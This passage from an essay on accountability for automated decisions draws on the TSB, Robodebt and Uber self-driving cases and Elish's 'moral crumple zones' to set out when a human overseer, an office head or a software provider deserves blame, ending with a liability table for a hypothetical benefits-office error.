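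In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new platform that then broke down, and many people could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had outsourced the work to a company in the same group, which relied on dozens of subcontractors. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed this arrangement properly, and had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without adequately checking the basis for it.

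A manager who buys a lending model is in much the same position, although the platform was not AI. Reasonable steps would include asking for the supplier's error rates, having someone competent check them on the bank's own customers, calculating how many reviewers the bank needs, and acting when an overseer reports a fault. Dated notes of these steps are the manager's best defence.

German law applies a related idea to business owners. Under a provision the CJEU quotes in *Deutsche Wohnen*, an owner commits an offence by neglecting supervision that would have prevented certain breaches. Proper supervision includes choosing supervisors carefully and monitoring them, so appointing one is not enough.

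The British regime does not cover benefits offices, but an office could adopt the same test for its accountable owner. The test is stricter than asking whether the owner was honest and fairer than blaming the owner for every error.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not use AI, is the best-documented case of individual responsibility for an automated government decision. From 2015 the government compared people's benefit records with tax office records of their annual income, which it spread evenly over the year. If someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, the calculation treated them as earning A$500 every fortnight. It could therefore produce a debt that did not exist, which the recipient had to disprove.

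The scheme was unlawful, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023 and referred several people to other bodies for investigation.

The Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government staff, finished first. In September 2024 it found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). They had not shown enough care, integrity and diligence in designing and running the scheme. The report named two former heads of the department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but SBS notes that it did not name the other ten.

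The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined six people and reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell was the general manager responsible for business integrity at the Department of Human Services, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) finds that he intentionally misled another department in 2015, during work on the proposal to Cabinet. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that in 2017 Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

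Neither finding led to a prosecution. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that the NACC thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions from its investigation. Both officials had already retired, so their employer could no longer demote or dismiss them. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC also made no recommendations.

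The corruption findings concern people who misled others about the scheme, not staff who failed to notice a wrong debt. In a case like this, it is right to look for serious personal fault among those who misled others, because a reviewer who checks one debt at a time cannot correct an unlawful formula, while an official who hides doubts about its legality can keep it in use for years.

The findings on Scott Morrison, minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, show how much the outcome depends on the test applied. The royal commission found that he had failed in his responsibility to make sure that the Cabinet was properly informed and the scheme lawful, a finding he rejected. The NACC cleared him of corruption and attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. These conclusions are compatible, because someone who believes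 a misleading briefing is not corrupt but may still have neglected to ask an obvious question. Abarca was fined for that kind of neglect, which an organisation will miss if it disciplines people only for dishonesty.

### The driver of the Uber test car

The officials behind Robodebt worked far from the individual decisions, whereas Rafaela Vasquez was present when the system she was assigned to supervise made them. On 18 March 2018 she was at the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, assigned to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark.

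In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising drivers ineffectively and having no measures against the inattention that automation encourages.

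The technical findings were worse for Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not allow for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, so that the two would not interfere. Some months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one.

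Vasquez still had a real chance to prevent the death. She had a clear duty and a working brake, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television programme. They said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone, which would still mean she was not watching the road.

It is therefore hard to call her conviction unjust in itself, but it is unjust compared with how Uber was treated. The company settled privately with Herzberg's family and had to stop testing in Arizona, yet no criminal court examined its decisions to disable the brakes and remove the second person. Anyone who looked only at the criminal record would conclude that one careless woman had caused the death.

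### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the operator's expense.

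Her examples come from older forms of automation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light meant only that the system had sent the command to close it, and the valve was stuck open. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Public accounts of both accidents stressed human error, although designers and managers had created the situations in which the operators and pilots made their mistakes.

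Laws that require a named overseer could make this problem worse by letting the organisation choose whom to blame. That would help agencies avoid responsibility, as Ben Green warned. After a scandal, a benefits office could announce that it has dismissed the caseworker responsible, while the head of the office keeps the software and the target of forty files a morning.

There is still a good case for holding overseers personally responsible. Large companies can treat fines as a business cost, and after *Deutsche Wohnen* a regulator can fine them without anyone at the company having to explain what they did. An individual who might lose a job or a licence has a reason to speak up that shareholders lack. The overseer is also sometimes the only person who can prevent the harm. Nobody at Uber's head office could have braked to avoid hitting Herzberg. If overseers were never held responsible,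 an organisation could hardly rely on them, and the people affected by its decisions would be right to think the role existed only for appearances.

Elish argues that the search for who is to blame should not stop at the operator. Her argument still allows for blaming some operators, but it leaves open when the blame should rest with them.

### When it is fair to blame the overseer

An overseer deserves blame for missing an error only if four conditions held at the time:

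- **Knowledge.** She knew what the system could get wrong and what should make her intervene, or would have known if she had paid attention to proper training.
- **Authority.** She could override or stop the system without permission and without fear of punishment.
- **Time.** She had enough of it to examine the case before the decision took effect.
- **Means.** She had the records that would reveal the error and controls that worked.

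If the overseer lacked the time, authority, knowledge or means to supervise the system, the blame should move to whoever controlled what was missing. The accountable owner usually controls the overseer's time and authority. Knowledge and means often depend on the provider, which writes the instructions and designs the screen.

The owner deserves the same protection. A head of office who asked the ministry for three more reviewers and received none has a good defence, provided she also reduced the number of files or stopped using the scores. If she kept the system running at full speed, she accepted the risk.

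Poor working conditions do not excuse dishonesty. A caseworker with 90 seconds for each file is not to blame for missing a date of birth, but she should not record that she compared documents she never opened. If staff make false records because their manager expects it, the manager is mostly to blame.

Investigators in aviation and medicine use the substitution test to separate personal failings from poor conditions. They ask whether another person with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The planted-error tests described earlier can supply the evidence. If most caseworkers catch nine in ten merged records and one repeatedly catches only four, the problem probably lies with her. If they all catch about half, the conditions are probably at fault and disciplining one caseworker is pointless.

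The response should also depend on how serious the lapse was. German labour courts offer a sensible model for employers' money claims against employees. An employee usually owes nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and most or all of it for gross negligence or intent.

### The benefits case under three versions of the facts

In each version the same claimant loses the same two payments, because the software merged her records with a namesake's.

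**The careless overseer.** The supplier warns in its instructions that the software sometimes merges people with the same name, and the caseworker has practised spotting this. She has two hours to review ten files, and the screen shows two dates of birth side by side. She approves all ten in five minutes while watching a video.

**The overloaded overseer.** The warning and the screen are the same, but she has one hour for forty files, or 90 seconds each. A proper review takes nine minutes, so she would need six hours. She has told the head of the office twice in writing that she cannot check the files, and nothing has changed.

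The supplier's engineers discover that an update has started to match people by name alone, but the company removes this from the notes it sends to customers. The caseworker has enough time to check, but the screen shows only one date of birth, and nothing in the file looks wrong.

The table's entries that mention the AI Act apply only once the Act's high-risk rules apply to the system. Until then, the office depends more heavily on its contract. In all three versions, the claimant's first claim is against the office, and she can make it without knowing which version is true.

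| Who | Careless overseer | Overloaded overseer | Defect the provider hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Restores the payments and compensates her. It cannot escape by blaming the caseworker. | The same, with a greater risk of a fine where national law allows one, because it knew about the workload. | Restores the payments and compensates her, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. It then claims the money back from the supplier. |
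| Head of the office (accountable owner) | Has to show that training, workload and checks were adequate. If they were, answers only for putting things right. | Bears the main responsibility inside the office, for ignoring two warnings. | Answers for the questions asked before buying and updating the software, and for suspending it and notifying the authorities once the fault is known. |
| Caseworker (designated overseer) | Bears the main responsibility inside the office. Discipline is fair because all four conditions held. | Is not to blame for the missed error, but would be for knowingly recording a review that she did not do. | Is not to blame for the missed error. Has to stop using the scores as soon as she suspects a fault. |
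| Software company (provider) | Normally owes nothing, if its warning was clear and the risk was acceptable with proper checks. | The same, unless it sold the system as needing only a few seconds of review. | Owes the office damages under the contract, possibly above the cap if it committed fraud, and risks a fine under the AI Act. Owes the claimant compensation under product liability law only for injury or other damage that the law covers. |
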